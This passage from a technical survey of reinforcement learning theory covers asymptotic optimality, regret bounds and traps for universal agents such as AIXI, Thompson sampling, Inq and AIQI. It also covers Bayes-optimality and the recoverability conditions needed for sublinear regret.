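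Finally, if the discount weights are γₜ = 1/(t(t+1)), no deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, even if it is incomputable. In the environment μ, up gives reward 1/2 and down gives reward 1/4. If a policy π presses down at every step from s to 2s, then at each step in the first half of this period, the down presses still to come carry at least a quarter of the remaining discount weight, so the value of π is at least 1/16 below the optimum. Those s/2 steps are a quarter of the first 2s steps, so the average gap at step 2s is at least 1/64. If π is weakly asymptotically optimal, this can happen only finitely often, so there is a step T after which every period from s to 2s includes a step at which π does not press down.

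As before, let ν reward exactly this behaviour, so that down gives a reward of 1 after any such period that began at step T or later. The policy π never receives this reward, so its value stays at 1/2 or less. An agent that pressed only down from step t would receive 1/4 on about half of the discount weight and 1 on the other half, for a value of about 5/8. The gap is therefore about 1/8 at every later step.

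Because the agent's horizon grows with its age, after a million steps it would have to press down for another million to find out whether doing so is worthwhile. If it ran such tests forever, they would repeatedly take up a fixed share of its life. If it stopped, it could miss a reward worth waiting for. Under geometric discounting, a useful test has a fixed length, so the share of time the agent spends on tests can go to zero.

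### Agents that succeed in the limit

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names added exploration, such as Thompson sampling, as a remedy for AIXI's failure. All the successful agents explore forever or as long as they have something to learn, but in different ways.

Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent for deterministic computable environments under geometric discounting. The agent numbers the environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At each step n, with probability 1/n, it also starts a burst of log n random actions. In a million steps, it starts about 14 bursts, which take up roughly 100 steps in total.

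Each time the agent rejects a model, it moves further down the list. It can never move past the true environment, so it eventually settles on some model. Suppose this model's best policy lost reward on a lasting share of steps. Infinitely many bursts would then begin at such steps. Each would have the same positive chance of following the truly optimal policy long enough to contradict the model, so at least one would do so with probability 1. The final model's best policy must therefore be optimal on average, and the bursts take up a vanishing share of the agent's time.

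An agent can satisfy this guarantee and still learn extremely slowly. In one example environment, pressing up gives a reward of 1/2, and pressing down 29 times in a row unlocks a reward of 1. An agent that pressed buttons at random would complete such a run after about 1.1 billion steps on average, or 18 minutes at one microsecond per step. As long as the agent with bursts chooses up based on its model, it can complete the run only during a burst. The expected number of bursts containing the run doesn't reach one until about step 10^20,000.

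Thompson sampling, the posterior sampling described earlier, reaches optimality in mean. In this version, the agent acts on each draw for one effective horizon. Leike and colleagues prove that E[Δₜ] → 0 in every environment of any countable class, with any discount weights. The proof has three steps:

1. The posterior probabilities converge, so a finite set of environments eventually holds nearly all the probability, and each member keeps a weight of at least some w > 0.
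2. The agent learns to predict the results of its own behaviour. This behaviour includes the best policy for every member of the set, since the agent may draw any of them. The members must therefore come to agree about what each of these policies would earn.
3. Suppose the agent draws ρ while the true environment is μ. The best policy for μ would earn almost as much in ρ. The best policy for ρ earns at least that much in ρ, and almost the same in μ, so it is nearly optimal.

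If the reward at step t has weight 1/(t(t+1)) and the horizon covers 99% of the remaining weight, a Thompson sampling agent that is a million steps old follows the optimal policy for one sampled environment for the next 99 million steps. The agent can still be optimal in mean, as long as samples that lead to much lower reward become ever less likely. Under a further condition on the environment, Thompson sampling also has sublinear regret.

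Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, as ν_∞ shows. The agent always has some chance of drawing a ν_k in which the better path should already be open, so it tries α infinitely often. Each time, after taking α once, it is committed to taking it again, and its value is then at least (γ − γ²)/2 below the optimum, or 0.045 for γ = 0.9.

Cohen and colleagues avoid such drops in value with an agent called Inq, for "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner". It usually acts like AIXI, but it also considers "expeditions", which are plans for m steps that maximise the information it expects to gain about its environment. For each length m, including expeditions it could have begun earlier, it takes the next action of the expedition with probability

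min{1/(m²(m+1)), η · expected information gain},

where η is a constant. The agent never commits itself to finishing an expedition. It makes a new random choice at every step, so a long expedition happens only if the agent chooses to continue it many times in a row.

If the prior has finite entropy, the agent can gain only a finite amount of information, so the expected gain from every expedition must go to zero, and so must the probability of exploring. Once no m-step plan is informative, the agent can predict the results of all m-step plans, and its choice of action is nearly optimal. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the horizon is bounded, Δₜ → 0 with probability 1 in every computable environment, including random ones. The horizon is bounded if, for any tolerance, some fixed number of steps covers all but that fraction of the remaining discount weight at every age. They suspect that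 no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal.

They also tested an approximation of Inq in simulated grids with one hidden source of reward. It did about as well as Thompson sampling on a 10 × 10 grid and better on a 20 × 20 grid. Grids are an easy test, however, because exploring them well only requires visiting new cells.

### An agent without a model of its environment

The agents above all learn a model of their environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves a similar result for AIQI, an agent that does not. For each action, AIQI predicts its discounted reward over the next H steps, rounded down to a multiple of 1/M. With constant probability τ it acts at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest prediction. The actual reward is known only after those H steps, so AIQI rotates among N ≥ H predictors, each making one prediction every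 N steps.

With suitable settings, AIQI's gap eventually stays at or below ε with probability 1. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires τ to be at most 0.0001, M at least 10,000, H = 917 and N at least 1,307. The gap need not go to zero, because the agent never stops taking some random actions. Kim and Lee note that no deterministic policy can guarantee that its gap eventually stays at or below ε when ε is less than 1/4, the size of the gap in the 2011 proof.

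The result requires a "grain of truth", meaning that the class of predictors must include the true probabilities of AIQI's own future rewards. Those rewards depend on AIQI's actions, which depend on the predictors, so the class must in effect contain a description of an agent that uses that same class. Kim and Lee satisfy this condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult the device. It answers at random where a definite answer would cause a contradiction. Thompson sampling and Inq need only the true environment in their class, so learning without a model requires a more demanding assumption.

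If some policy could become optimal from a history that another agent produced, then AIXI can too. AIQI may fail to do so because it learns the value of the other agent's behaviour instead of its own.

The table compares the conditions for each result. It includes BayesExp, an agent by Lattimore and Hutter that adds whole phases of information-seeking to Bayesian planning.

| Agent | Asymptotic optimality | Environments | Discounting |
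|---|---|---|---|
| Random bursts | Weak | Deterministic and computable | Geometric |
| BayesExp | Weak | Countable class, may be random | Horizon grows more slowly than age |
| Thompson sampling | In mean | Countable class, may be random | Any |
| Inq | Strong | Countable class, may be random | Bounded horizon |
| AIQI | Strong, up to ε | Any class with a grain of truth | Geometric |

None of these results contradicts the 2011 theorem. For the class of all computable environments, none of the agents is computable. The first proof doesn't apply to Inq and AIQI because they act at random. The probability of a long run can be small at every step even if there is no step T after which such runs stop.

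### Why no waiting time follows

Each of these agents learns any given ν_k in finite time, but no single time is enough for every k, for the same reason as with the door that opens only from step k. An agent that is nearly optimal in ν_∞ from step T onwards rarely presses α twice after that, so if k is larger than T, it probably won't find the better path soon after step k.

How long the agent takes to find the path after step k depends heavily on its prior. Suppose a Thompson sampler last tried α twice at step 1,000, and k = 1,001. With a prior of 2^(−k−1) on ν_k, the chance that a draw leads to a new attempt is about 1 in 10^301. With a prior of 1/(2k(k+1)), the agent needs on the order of a thousand draws. The theorem gives the same limit for both priors.

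Constant random exploration, as in AIQI, can limit the delay in this family because an attempt takes only two presses. But the delay grows quickly with the number of presses an attempt requires. If AIQI's predictions favour up, it presses down with a probability of only 0.00005 at each step, given the settings above. The first run of 29 down presses would take about 10^125 steps.

No form of exploration gives a uniform regret bound for all computable environments. Consider environments that give a reward of 1 whenever the agent's button matches the next symbol of a hidden binary sequence, where the first T symbols are arbitrary and the rest are zero. Each of these environments is computable because a program can store the first T symbols in a table. Averaged over all possible choices of those symbols, any agent matches half of them, so for at least one choice its expected reward falls at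 least T/2 short of the optimum. The worst-case regret after T steps is therefore at least T/2 for every T, even though the agent's actions have no lasting effect in these environments.

Each proof has a step that prevents it from giving a rate. The proof for Thompson sampling starts after the posterior has settled, and there is no bound on how long that takes. The proof for AIQI starts once the predictions are accurate to within a certain tolerance, which is about 10^(−1,682) for two actions and the settings above. The theorem it uses guarantees that the predictions will eventually become this accurate but doesn't bound the time required.

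Inq's proof contains an explicit bound. In the environment μ, the expected number of steps at which the probability of starting an m-step expedition exceeds x is at most

m · η · (entropy of the prior) / (w(μ) · x^(m+1)),

where w(μ) is the prior weight of μ. For ten-step expeditions, η = 1, an entropy of 10 nats, w(μ) = 2⁻²⁰ and x = 0.0001, this is about 10^52 steps. The bound is finite for every environment, but an infinite class contains environments with arbitrarily small weights, so it has no finite maximum.

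A finite guarantee needs a further assumption, such as a limit on the complexity of the environment. At most 2^(n+1) environments have programs of n bits or fewer. Given a list of these environments, MERL would have a bound on its number of bad steps proportional to 2ⁿ. Someone would have to supply the list, because no program can pick out all the programs that define a valid environment.

Even this limits only the number of bad steps, not when they occur. Suppose an environment behaves like ν_∞ while running some n-bit program in the background, and opens the better path when that program halts. The environment's description is only slightly longer than n bits, but the longest running time of any n-bit program that eventually halts grows faster than every computable function of n. The last bad step can therefore come later than any time computable from n. Bounding its time also requires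 assuming a limit on how long an environment can wait before it does something new.

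## Environments with irreversible mistakes

An agent searching for a hidden code may take an extremely long time to find it, but it loses only the reward it misses while searching. Other environments contain traps, which are situations of low reward that the agent can never leave, so a single action can reduce its reward forever. If the agent can recognise a trap only after entering it, there may be no finite time by which it is guaranteed to perform near-optimally, even when the class contains only two simple environments and the agent has a full description of both.

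### Two doors

Leike gives an example that goes back to Marcus Hutter. The agent's first action opens door A or door B. In environment μ₁, door A leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and door B leads to a reward of 0 forever. Environment μ₂ swaps the doors.

Suppose a policy opens door A with probability p. An informed policy earns T in T steps, so the regret is

R(T) = (1 − p)T in μ₁, and R(T) = pT in μ₂.

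The agent's expected regrets in the two environments add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more, whatever the agent does after the first step. Choosing the door by a fair coin toss gives T/2 in both environments, so the minimax regret is exactly T/2. The minimax average loss therefore stays at 1/2 however long the agent runs, and no waiting time is long enough to guarantee a smaller loss. With K doors, only one of them good, the minimax regret rises to (1 − 1/K)T.

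The agent learns which environment it is in from its first reward, but by then it can no longer use this knowledge. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk it. Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that traps rule out sublinear regret even for some finite classes of environments.

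The agent's loss depends on how bad the trap is. If the worse door gives a reward of 0.98 per step instead of 0, the minimax regret is 0.01T, and choosing by coin toss keeps the expected average loss at 0.01 from the first step. A permanent trap therefore sets a minimum average loss, while a temporary one only lengthens the time needed to approach optimality. If the wrong door holds the agent for L steps before releasing it to the good side, a coin toss has an expected regret of L/2, and the average loss falls to ε after L/(2ε) steps. For L = 1 million and ε = 0.01, this takes 50 million steps.

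Harm can be irreparable even when the agent can leave every state. A bandit agent can make up for any bad pull if rewards lie between 0 and 1, but not if the loss from a single pull is unbounded. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies bandits with unbounded losses in which the agent may abstain instead of acting. It proves two impossibility results about the need for caution and its limits, and gives a cautious algorithm with sublinear regret when the situations the agent faces come from a fixed probability distribution.

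### Agents that count as optimal inside a trap

In the two-door example, no action makes any difference from the second step on, so every policy is optimal from then on. Both criteria measure value only from the history the agent has reached, so every policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in both environments and has a sample complexity of at most 1.

Lattimore and colleagues point out that sample complexity can favour entering a trap. Suppose an agent faces a million buttons, one of which, once pressed, gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. An extra button, marked "exit", ends all reward forever. An agent that tries the buttons in turn may need a million steps, and with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1 nearly all of them count as bad. An agent that presses "exit" immediately has only one bad step. Regret ranks the two agents sensibly, since the first loses at most a million and the second loses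 T.

Lattimore and colleagues describe the classes in which this happens as unrealistic. They attribute the problem to the criterion, not to their algorithm MERL, which would not jump into the trap. But MERL's guarantee for finite lists of environments and the limit theorems for all computable environments use these criteria, so neither the guarantee nor the theorems rule out an agent that loses almost all its reward through an early mistake.

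### Destroyed or incapacitated

Asymptotic optimality also pushes agents towards traps. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, under one assumption about the true environment, an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself.

Their theorem concerns events, which are sets of infinite histories. One such event is the agent's destruction. An event E is "accessible infinitely often" if there are

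- a deterministic plan that a program can compute,
- a type of situation that a program can recognise and that occurs infinitely often, and
- a number of steps k and a probability ε > 0,

such that following the plan for k steps from any such situation makes E happen with probability greater than ε. Otherwise E "becomes inaccessible". Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if its own destruction becomes inaccessible. They reason that a person or an autopilot that can no longer destroy itself has lost much of its normal capacity to act. They leave the exact meaning of destruction open, because the theorem holds for every event.

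The "No Heaven" assumption is that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1, the highest possible value. The agent may still receive rewards of 1 infinitely often. The assumption excludes cases where the agent would eventually have nothing better to look for. An agent that earns 0.99 at every step has to keep looking.

Under this assumption, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The proof begins with plans that are one step long:

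1. Suppose a situation occurs infinitely often, but the agent follows some plan from it only n − 1 times.
2. Consider an environment that is identical to the true one until the agent has followed the plan n times, and then gives the maximum reward forever. It is computable, because a program can count the attempts.
3. In this environment, the agent is infinitely often one action away from a value of 1, but never takes that action. It sees exactly what it would see in the true environment, so its value does not approach 1. The gap therefore fails to vanish, which contradicts strong optimality.
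4. The agent must therefore follow every one-step plan infinitely often. It then also follows every two-step plan infinitely often, since it is infinitely often one action short of completing it, and so on for longer plans.
5. If E is accessible infinitely often, one of these plans leads to E with probability greater than ε. The probability that E has not happened after n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero.

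For ε = 0.01, 459 attempts make E at least 99% likely. Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proofs from 2011 also use an environment that rewards whatever the agent has stopped trying.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a childhood memory. One of them used to wonder whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he could never rule out that he was missing a great opportunity. An asymptotically optimal agent has to jump, and if it survives it has to jump again, because in some computable environment the next jump is the first that lets it fly.

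A similar theorem holds for weakly optimal agents, except that the event may remain accessible in increasingly rare situations. Thompson sampling is optimal in mean, and Leike left open whether it is also weakly optimal. But Cohen and colleagues state that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything, even in environments that violate the No Heaven assumption. They add that AIXI, which may stop exploring, seems to behave reasonably given this danger.

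The theorem gives no time by which the agent's destruction becomes likely. The attempts can become so rare that the agent very probably survives for any period anyone cares about. "Incapacitated" also covers some fairly harmless outcomes. Suppose an agent keeps improving its safeguards, so that every plan to destroy it has a chance of success that shrinks towards zero. Then no fixed ε works, so the agent counts as incapacitated, although it may have lost nothing it wants.

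The result also depends on the size of the class of environments. An agent that excludes environments where the thousandth jump succeeds after 999 failures does not have to keep jumping. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against requiring optimality in every computable environment, but it does not show that a learning agent must take such risks to meet a weaker requirement. Cohen and colleagues stress that asymptotic optimality is already much weaker than sublinear regret.

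### Infinite diameter in finite decision processes

A trap makes the diameter of a finite MDP infinite, so bounds like UCRL2's no longer apply. But the diameter can also be infinite just because the description of the MDP includes states the agent can never reach, which is harmless. In the video game Breakout, for example, a screen could show a wall with a hole only in its middle, but no sequence of moves produces that wall from an intact one.

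Ronan Fruit, Matteo Pirotta and Alessandro Lazaric study this case in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*. An optimistic algorithm like UCRL2 assumes that states it has never visited have high rewards and keeps trying to reach them even when they are unreachable, so its regret grows linearly. Their algorithm, TUCRL, limits these attempts. Once it has taken an action in a state more than about √(t/(SA)) times by step t, it plans as if that action could not lead from there to any unvisited state. With S = 25 states and A = 10 actions, this threshold is 63 visits after a million steps. The threshold rises with t, so TUCRL occasionally allows for that possibility again.

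Up to logarithms, the regret of TUCRL is of order

D√(ΓS′AT) + D²S³A,

where S′ is the number of reachable states, S is the number of all states, and D and Γ refer only to the reachable part. With 20 reachable and five unreachable states, ten actions, D = 40 and Γ = 20, an average loss of 0.01 takes about 10¹¹ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. For the reachable part alone, UCRL2's guarantee gives about 6 × 10¹⁰ on the same scale, so the unreachable states make little difference.

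In a simulated taxi problem with 500 states, 100 of them unreachable, the regret of an optimistic algorithm based on UCRL2 grew linearly, while TUCRL learned to act well. Both algorithms used much narrower confidence intervals than their proofs require, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test their regret bounds.

TUCRL does not protect an agent from traps. Its proof assumes that the agent starts in a set of states that it can never leave and within which it can always get from any state to any other. The two-door problem violates this assumption at the first step.

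Unreachable states still increase the agent's regret, because it can never be sure that they are unreachable. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric show this by comparing two environments. The agent starts in state x, where action d gives a reward of 1/2 and action b gives none. In environment M₀, both actions leave the agent in x. In M_ε, action b moves it with probability ε to a state y, where it can get a reward of 1 at every step. The diameter of M_ε is D = 1/ε, and that of M₀ is infinite.

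Until it reaches y, the agent sees the same things in both environments. Suppose it takes action b N times during T steps in M₀. Each attempt loses 1/2, so its regret there is N/2. Now put the same agent in M_ε with ε = 1/N. The probability that all N attempts fail is

(1 − 1/N)^N,

which is at least 1/3 for N ≥ 10. When they all fail, the agent loses at least 1/2 per step on average compared with the optimal policy, so its expected regret in M_ε is at least T/6.

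Keeping regret logarithmic in M₀ leaves the agent too few attempts to do well in M_ε. If its regret in M₀ is at most 10 ln T, it can make at most 20 ln T attempts. For D = 1,000, its average loss in M_ε is then at least 1/6 for any run of up to e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) steps, which would take about 160 million years at one microsecond per step. An agent that makes √T attempts reaches 1,000 attempts after a million steps, but its regret in M₀ grows like √T.

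Therefore, no algorithm can both have logarithmic regret in M₀ and stop incurring linear regret in every M_ε within a time polynomial in 1/ε. Prior knowledge removes this conflict. If the agent knows that the bias span, the most total reward it can gain by starting in a better state, is at most 1,000, then ε is either 0 or at least 0.001, so about 4,600 failed attempts are enough for 99% confidence that y is unreachable. Without such knowledge, Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric recommend giving up logarithmic regret, because a finite-time guarantee is more useful than a better rate in the limit. Sublinear regret can therefore be possible even when the diameter is infinite, as long as the agent isn't forced to choose between two doors.

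### Optimality on average under a prior

If no policy can do well in every environment, one can ask instead for the best average performance. A Bayes-optimal policy maximises

sum over ν of w(ν) · V(π, ν),

where w(ν) is the prior probability of environment ν and V(π, ν) is the value of policy π there at the start. Such a policy exists whether or not the environments contain traps. It is optimal in this sense from the first step, so the question of how soon it approaches optimality does not arise.

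The agent may still lose reward forever in the actual environment. If it gives μ₁ a probability of 0.7, the Bayes-optimal choice is door A. This choice loses 0.3 per step when averaged over the prior, and no policy does better. If the true environment is μ₂, the agent's regret is T.

Kosoy points out that whether an environment has a trap can depend on how the uncertainty is described. Suppose that in a single environment, a fair coin tossed after the agent's choice determines which door is good. Even an agent that knows this environment completely earns only T/2 on average, so every policy has zero regret. An agent that considers μ₁ and μ₂ equally likely faces the same odds, but its worst-case regret is at least T/2. Bayes-optimality treats these two cases the same way because it doesn't distinguish ignorance from chance, as regret does.

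When an agent can undo its mistakes, the choice of prior may not matter in the long run. Leike considers finite MDPs in which the agent can always recover, with a discount function whose effective horizon grows without limit. As the horizon grows, an agent could explore everything again and lose only a share of value that shrinks to zero. The Bayes-optimal policy does at least as well on average over the agent's current beliefs, and the true environment keeps a positive weight in those beliefs. The Bayes-optimal agent is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in every such environment, as long as the prior excludes none of them. With a bounded horizon, a bad prior can still prevent the agent from exploring, even without traps.

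### Unlearnable priors and the cost of computation

Kosoy calls a prior learnable if some algorithm's average loss under it goes to zero as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Priors with traps are generally unlearnable. If the prior puts equal weight on the two doors, for example, the average loss is 1/2 for every γ.

Some priors with traps are learnable because the agent can collect evidence safely. Suppose the wrong door is still a trap, but door A has a keyhole that the agent can look through before opening either door. Each look takes one step, earns no reward, and has probability 0.6 of correctly showing whether A is the good door. An agent that knows T can look 50 ln T times and follow the majority. By Hoeffding's inequality, it then chooses the wrong door with probability at most 1/T, so its regret is at most about 50 ln T + 1. When T is about 55,000, the average loss per step is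 at most about 0.01.

For unlearnable priors, Kosoy sees approximate Bayes-optimality as the only obvious requirement left. But finding a Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard in the number of states and hypotheses, so probably no polynomial-time algorithm can always find one. Posterior sampling approaches Bayes-optimality efficiently when there are no traps and the agent can plan for each sampled environment. Kosoy suspects that no comparable method works for priors with traps in general, but has no proof. Even checking whether a prior is learnable is NP-hard.

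Kosoy therefore proposes looking for special kinds of prior that are easier to check. In one proposal, each hypothesis comes with a list of safe actions for every state, including an optimal one. The agent explores only actions it knows to be safe. What it learns may rule out some hypotheses and so show that more actions are safe to explore. Eventually it either knows enough safe actions to act optimally or gets stuck, and she argues that one can efficiently calculate in advance which will happen. However, the method requires these lists to be reliable, and they already contain much of what an agent facing an unknown trap doesn't know.

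### The objection that the prior decides everything

In environments with traps, a small difference between priors can have permanent effects. Suppose an agent earns 0.9 per step and can pull a lever that leads either to a reward of 1 per step forever or to 0 forever. A Bayes-optimal agent pulls the lever if it considers a trap less than 10% likely. An agent that initially assigns a trap 9% probability pulls it, while one that assigns 11% never does and so never gets evidence about it. The cautious agent loses 0.1 per step forever if the lever is good, and the other loses 0.9 per step forever if it is a trap. Both agents are Bayes-optimal, and Bayes-optimality provides no reason to prefer either prior.

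Leike objects that this makes Bayes-optimality highly subjective. Priors can be constructed that make AIXI imitate almost any computable policy. Those priors are an extreme case, but the lever example shows that the problem doesn't depend on strange priors.

An early attempt to defend the Bayes-optimal policy more objectively used Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter proved in 2002 that the Bayes-optimal policy has this property for any prior that gives every environment a positive weight. If another policy did better in one environment and no worse in the rest, its average performance under the prior would be higher, contradicting the definition of Bayes-optimality.

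But Pareto optimality excludes very little. With two doors, a policy's value is p in μ₁ and 1 − p in μ₂, so any gain in one environment is an equal loss in the other, and every policy is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is also Pareto optimal in any class that contains all computable environments. For any policy, their proof constructs "buddy" environments that give it high reward and competing policies low reward, so no competing policy does at least as well in every environment.

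Kosoy raises a further objection, which she calls "Bayesian paranoia". An agent that finds it plausible that lifting its left arm leads to hell will never lift it, so it will never discover that it was wrong. Good average performance over a prior therefore doesn't explain why an intelligent agent succeeds in the actual world. In her view, some optimism may be part of rationality, and it has worked well in the past. Early experimenters with electricity and chemistry could not have known that their experiments were safe, but they had few other ways to make progress. She suggests optimism when uncertainty is easy to resolve and pessimism when it is hard to resolve.

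A defender of Bayes-optimality can reply that good priors need not be a coincidence. Animals have evolved with many different priors, and the survivors have ones that suit their world. Designers could likewise choose a prior for the world we live in and give up guarantees for a broad class of environments. This explains how a good prior could arise, but evolution selects good priors through the deaths of many animals with bad ones, so it cannot correct a prior whose first mistake destroys the whole population.

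## Recoverable environments and agents that can ask for help

In the two-door example, no agent can guarantee sublinear regret if it might face either environment and learns which one only by opening a door. A guarantee of sublinear regret therefore needs a further assumption, and theorists have mainly used two. The first is that the agent can always repair its mistakes, which excludes the two-door example. The second is that someone who knows which actions are safe will help when asked, so the agent can learn about the doors before opening one.

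### Switching to the optimal policy late

Leike and colleagues compare two agents that both follow the optimal policy π⋆ from step t onwards. One has followed it from the start, while the other has spent the first t − 1 steps on the policy π that leaves it worst off. The difference in the value they can expect is

ρₜ = sup over π of |E[V⋆(μ, hₜ) under π⋆] − E[V⋆(μ, hₜ) under π]|.

The environment μ is recoverable if ρₜ → 0, which means that the share of value lost to a bad start becomes negligible if the agent switches late enough. In a bandit, ρₜ is always 0 because pulls have no after-effects. In each of the two-door environments, ρₜ is 1 from the second step on.

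Recoverability also depends on how the agent discounts future rewards. Suppose one room gives a reward of 1 per step, another gives nothing, and the corridor between them takes 100 steps to walk. An agent that starts in the good room should stay there, and the worst policy leaves it in the empty room at step t. Under a constant discount factor of 0.99, the agent loses 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, of the value by having to walk back, whatever t is. The environment is therefore not recoverable, although the agent can always return. With a one-step corridor, the agent would still lose 1% at every t. For an environment like this to be recoverable with a fixed effective horizon, the way back would have to keep getting shorter or lose the agent less reward as time passes, which few environments allow.

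A growing horizon removes this difficulty. With the weights γₜ = e^(−√t)/√t, an example from Leike and colleagues, the 99% horizon is about 9,200 steps at step one million. The agent then loses about 39% of the value if it makes the same walk at step 10,000, 5% at step one million and 0.5% at step 100 million. With any discount function whose horizon grows without limit, every finite environment is recoverable if the agent can always get back to the states that matter, even if it cannot observe its state.

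### The regret theorem

Leike and colleagues prove that an agent's regret over m steps is o(m), or sublinear, if three conditions hold:

- the environment is recoverable;
- the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, so its expected value gap E[Δₜ] goes to zero;
- the discount weights are positive, never increase, and give an effective horizon Hₜ(ε), measured with tolerance ε, that grows more slowly than t.

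Each requirement on the weights rules out one way an agent could have good discounted value but high regret. An agent ignores steps with zero weight, so it may lose reward on all of them. If the weights oscillate, it may sacrifice reward whenever the weight is low. If the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, as with the weights 1/(t(t+1)), the agent may repeatedly spend a fixed share of its life exploring.

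The proof compares the agent with the policy that earns the most undiscounted reward in m steps. Let dₜ be the difference between their expected rewards at step t. From any step t, the discounted average of the later differences is at most

2ρₜ + E[Δₜ].

The first term accounts for the two policies possibly having reached different situations by step t, and the second accounts for the agent acting suboptimally in its own situation. Both terms go to zero, so for any ε there is a step t₀ after which the discounted average stays below ε.

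A lemma converts this statement about discounted averages into one about total reward:

regret ≤ t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + ((1+ε)/(1−ε)) · H_m(ε).

The steps before t₀ can lose at most 1 each, which gives the first term. For the remaining steps, Leike and colleagues write the undiscounted sum of the differences as a weighted sum of discounted averages that start at t₀, t₀ + 1, and so on up to m. Under a constant discount factor, the first average has weight 1/(1−γ) and the others have weight 1. Each average is below ε, which gives the second term. The last term arises because the discounted averages include steps after m, which the regret does not count.

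With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps, and the bound is roughly

t₀ + 0.01m + 468.

The average loss therefore falls to 0.02 once m reaches about 100 · (t₀ + 468). Everything in this expression is known except t₀.

### What is missing for a rate

To turn the theorem into a waiting time, one would need t₀ as a function of ε. That requires a rate for the environment's recovery, ρₜ, and one for the agent's learning, E[Δₜ]. The corridor shows how a rate would follow. With the weights e^(−√t)/√t, ρₜ is about 50/√t for large t, so 2ρₜ is about 100/√t. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the agent's expected gap also shrinks like 100/√t. The sum is then 200/√t, which falls below ε at

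t₀(ε) = 40,000/ε².

If we leave out the horizon term, which is small here, the regret is at most about 40,000/ε² + εm. The lemma holds for every ε, so we can choose the value that minimizes this bound, ε = (80,000/m)^(1/3). The regret is then at most about 65 · m^(2/3), and the average loss is at most about 0.01 after 2.7 × 10¹¹ steps, or about three days at one microsecond per step.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumed learning rate. If the expected gap fell only like 1/ln t, the theorem would still hold, but t₀ would be about e^(1/ε), and reaching the same average loss would take about 7 × 10⁴⁷ steps.

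The conversion through discounted value also loosens the bound. A single walk through the corridor loses at most 100 units of reward if we count the loss directly, but in the lemma, recovery alone accounts for a t₀ of 10,000/ε², or 100 million steps for ε = 0.01.

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class, so by the theorem it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of the class, provided the discount weights meet the conditions. But no formula for t₀ is known, and no single t₀ works for every environment in a class like ν₁, ν₂, …, where the better path may open arbitrarily late.

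A class of 1,000 bandits from the same paper shows how much the early loss can depend on the agent. In each bandit, arm 1 gives a reward of 0.999, one other arm gives 1, and the remaining 999 give 0. The agent isn't told which arm gives 1. Thompson sampling tries about 500 arms before it finds the right one, and loses about 500 in reward. With γ = 0.99 and a uniform prior, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls arm 1 and loses only 1 in the first thousand steps. But it never improves, so its regret grows linearly and exceeds that of Thompson sampling after about 500,000 steps.

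Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the environment can have linear regret, because it maximises discounted reward. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 for ten steps and then nothing, while another gives 0.5 forever. With γ = 0.9, the first has a normalised discounted value of 0.65 and the second 0.5, so the agent presses the first. After the tenth step, it gets 0.5 less per step than it would have from the second.

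### Earlier conditions based on average reward

Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, studied the same problem without discounting. The agent aims for the highest long-run average reward, and Ryabko and Hutter call an environment recoverable if that average remains attainable after every finite history. For any countable class of such environments, some policy brings its average reward close to the optimum infinitely often, though the average may fall far below the optimum in between.

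Ryabko and Hutter need a stronger condition, value-stability, to keep the average near the optimum. Suppose an agent has taken k arbitrary actions and then learns what the environment is. In a value-stable environment, it can catch up with an agent that was optimal from the start, except for a loss that grows more slowly than k. The probability of failing to catch up must also shrink at a rate that doesn't depend on the history. Every finite MDP in which some policy keeps returning to all the states is value-stable. For any countable class of value-stable environments, one policy attains the best long-run average in all of them with probability 1.

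In the deterministic case, that policy acts as if the first environment in its list that fits the history were the true one. From time to time, it also tests an environment where a higher average reward would be possible, by acting optimally for it and checking whether the expected reward arrives. The agent has to recover after each failed test, but it can delay testing until the reward lost is a small share of its total. The theorem gives no rate because the time until the agent reaches the true environment depends on that environment's place in the list and on how long the tests take.

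A class of two-button environments shows why recovery has to be this fast. In the base environment, button A gives a reward of 1 and button B gives 0. In environment s, B gives 2 if the agent has pressed A at least s times and its longest run of consecutive B presses exceeds its total number of A presses. After a mistake of k steps, the agent needs at most about k steps to recover, so the optimum always remains attainable. But the more often the agent has pressed A, the longer it must press B to test for a reward of 2, so each test takes up a large share of its steps so far, as under the weights 1/(t(t+1)). An agent that succeeds in every environment s must keep running such tests forever, so in the base environment its average reward repeatedly falls below 1/2, when it could be 1.

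Value-stability is not necessary. If the base environment is removed from this class, the agent knows that a long enough run of B will yield reward, so it can keep testing until one does. Value-stability is also not sufficient for an uncountable class, such as the class of all binary sequences to be predicted, because for any deterministic agent there is a sequence that makes it wrong at every step.

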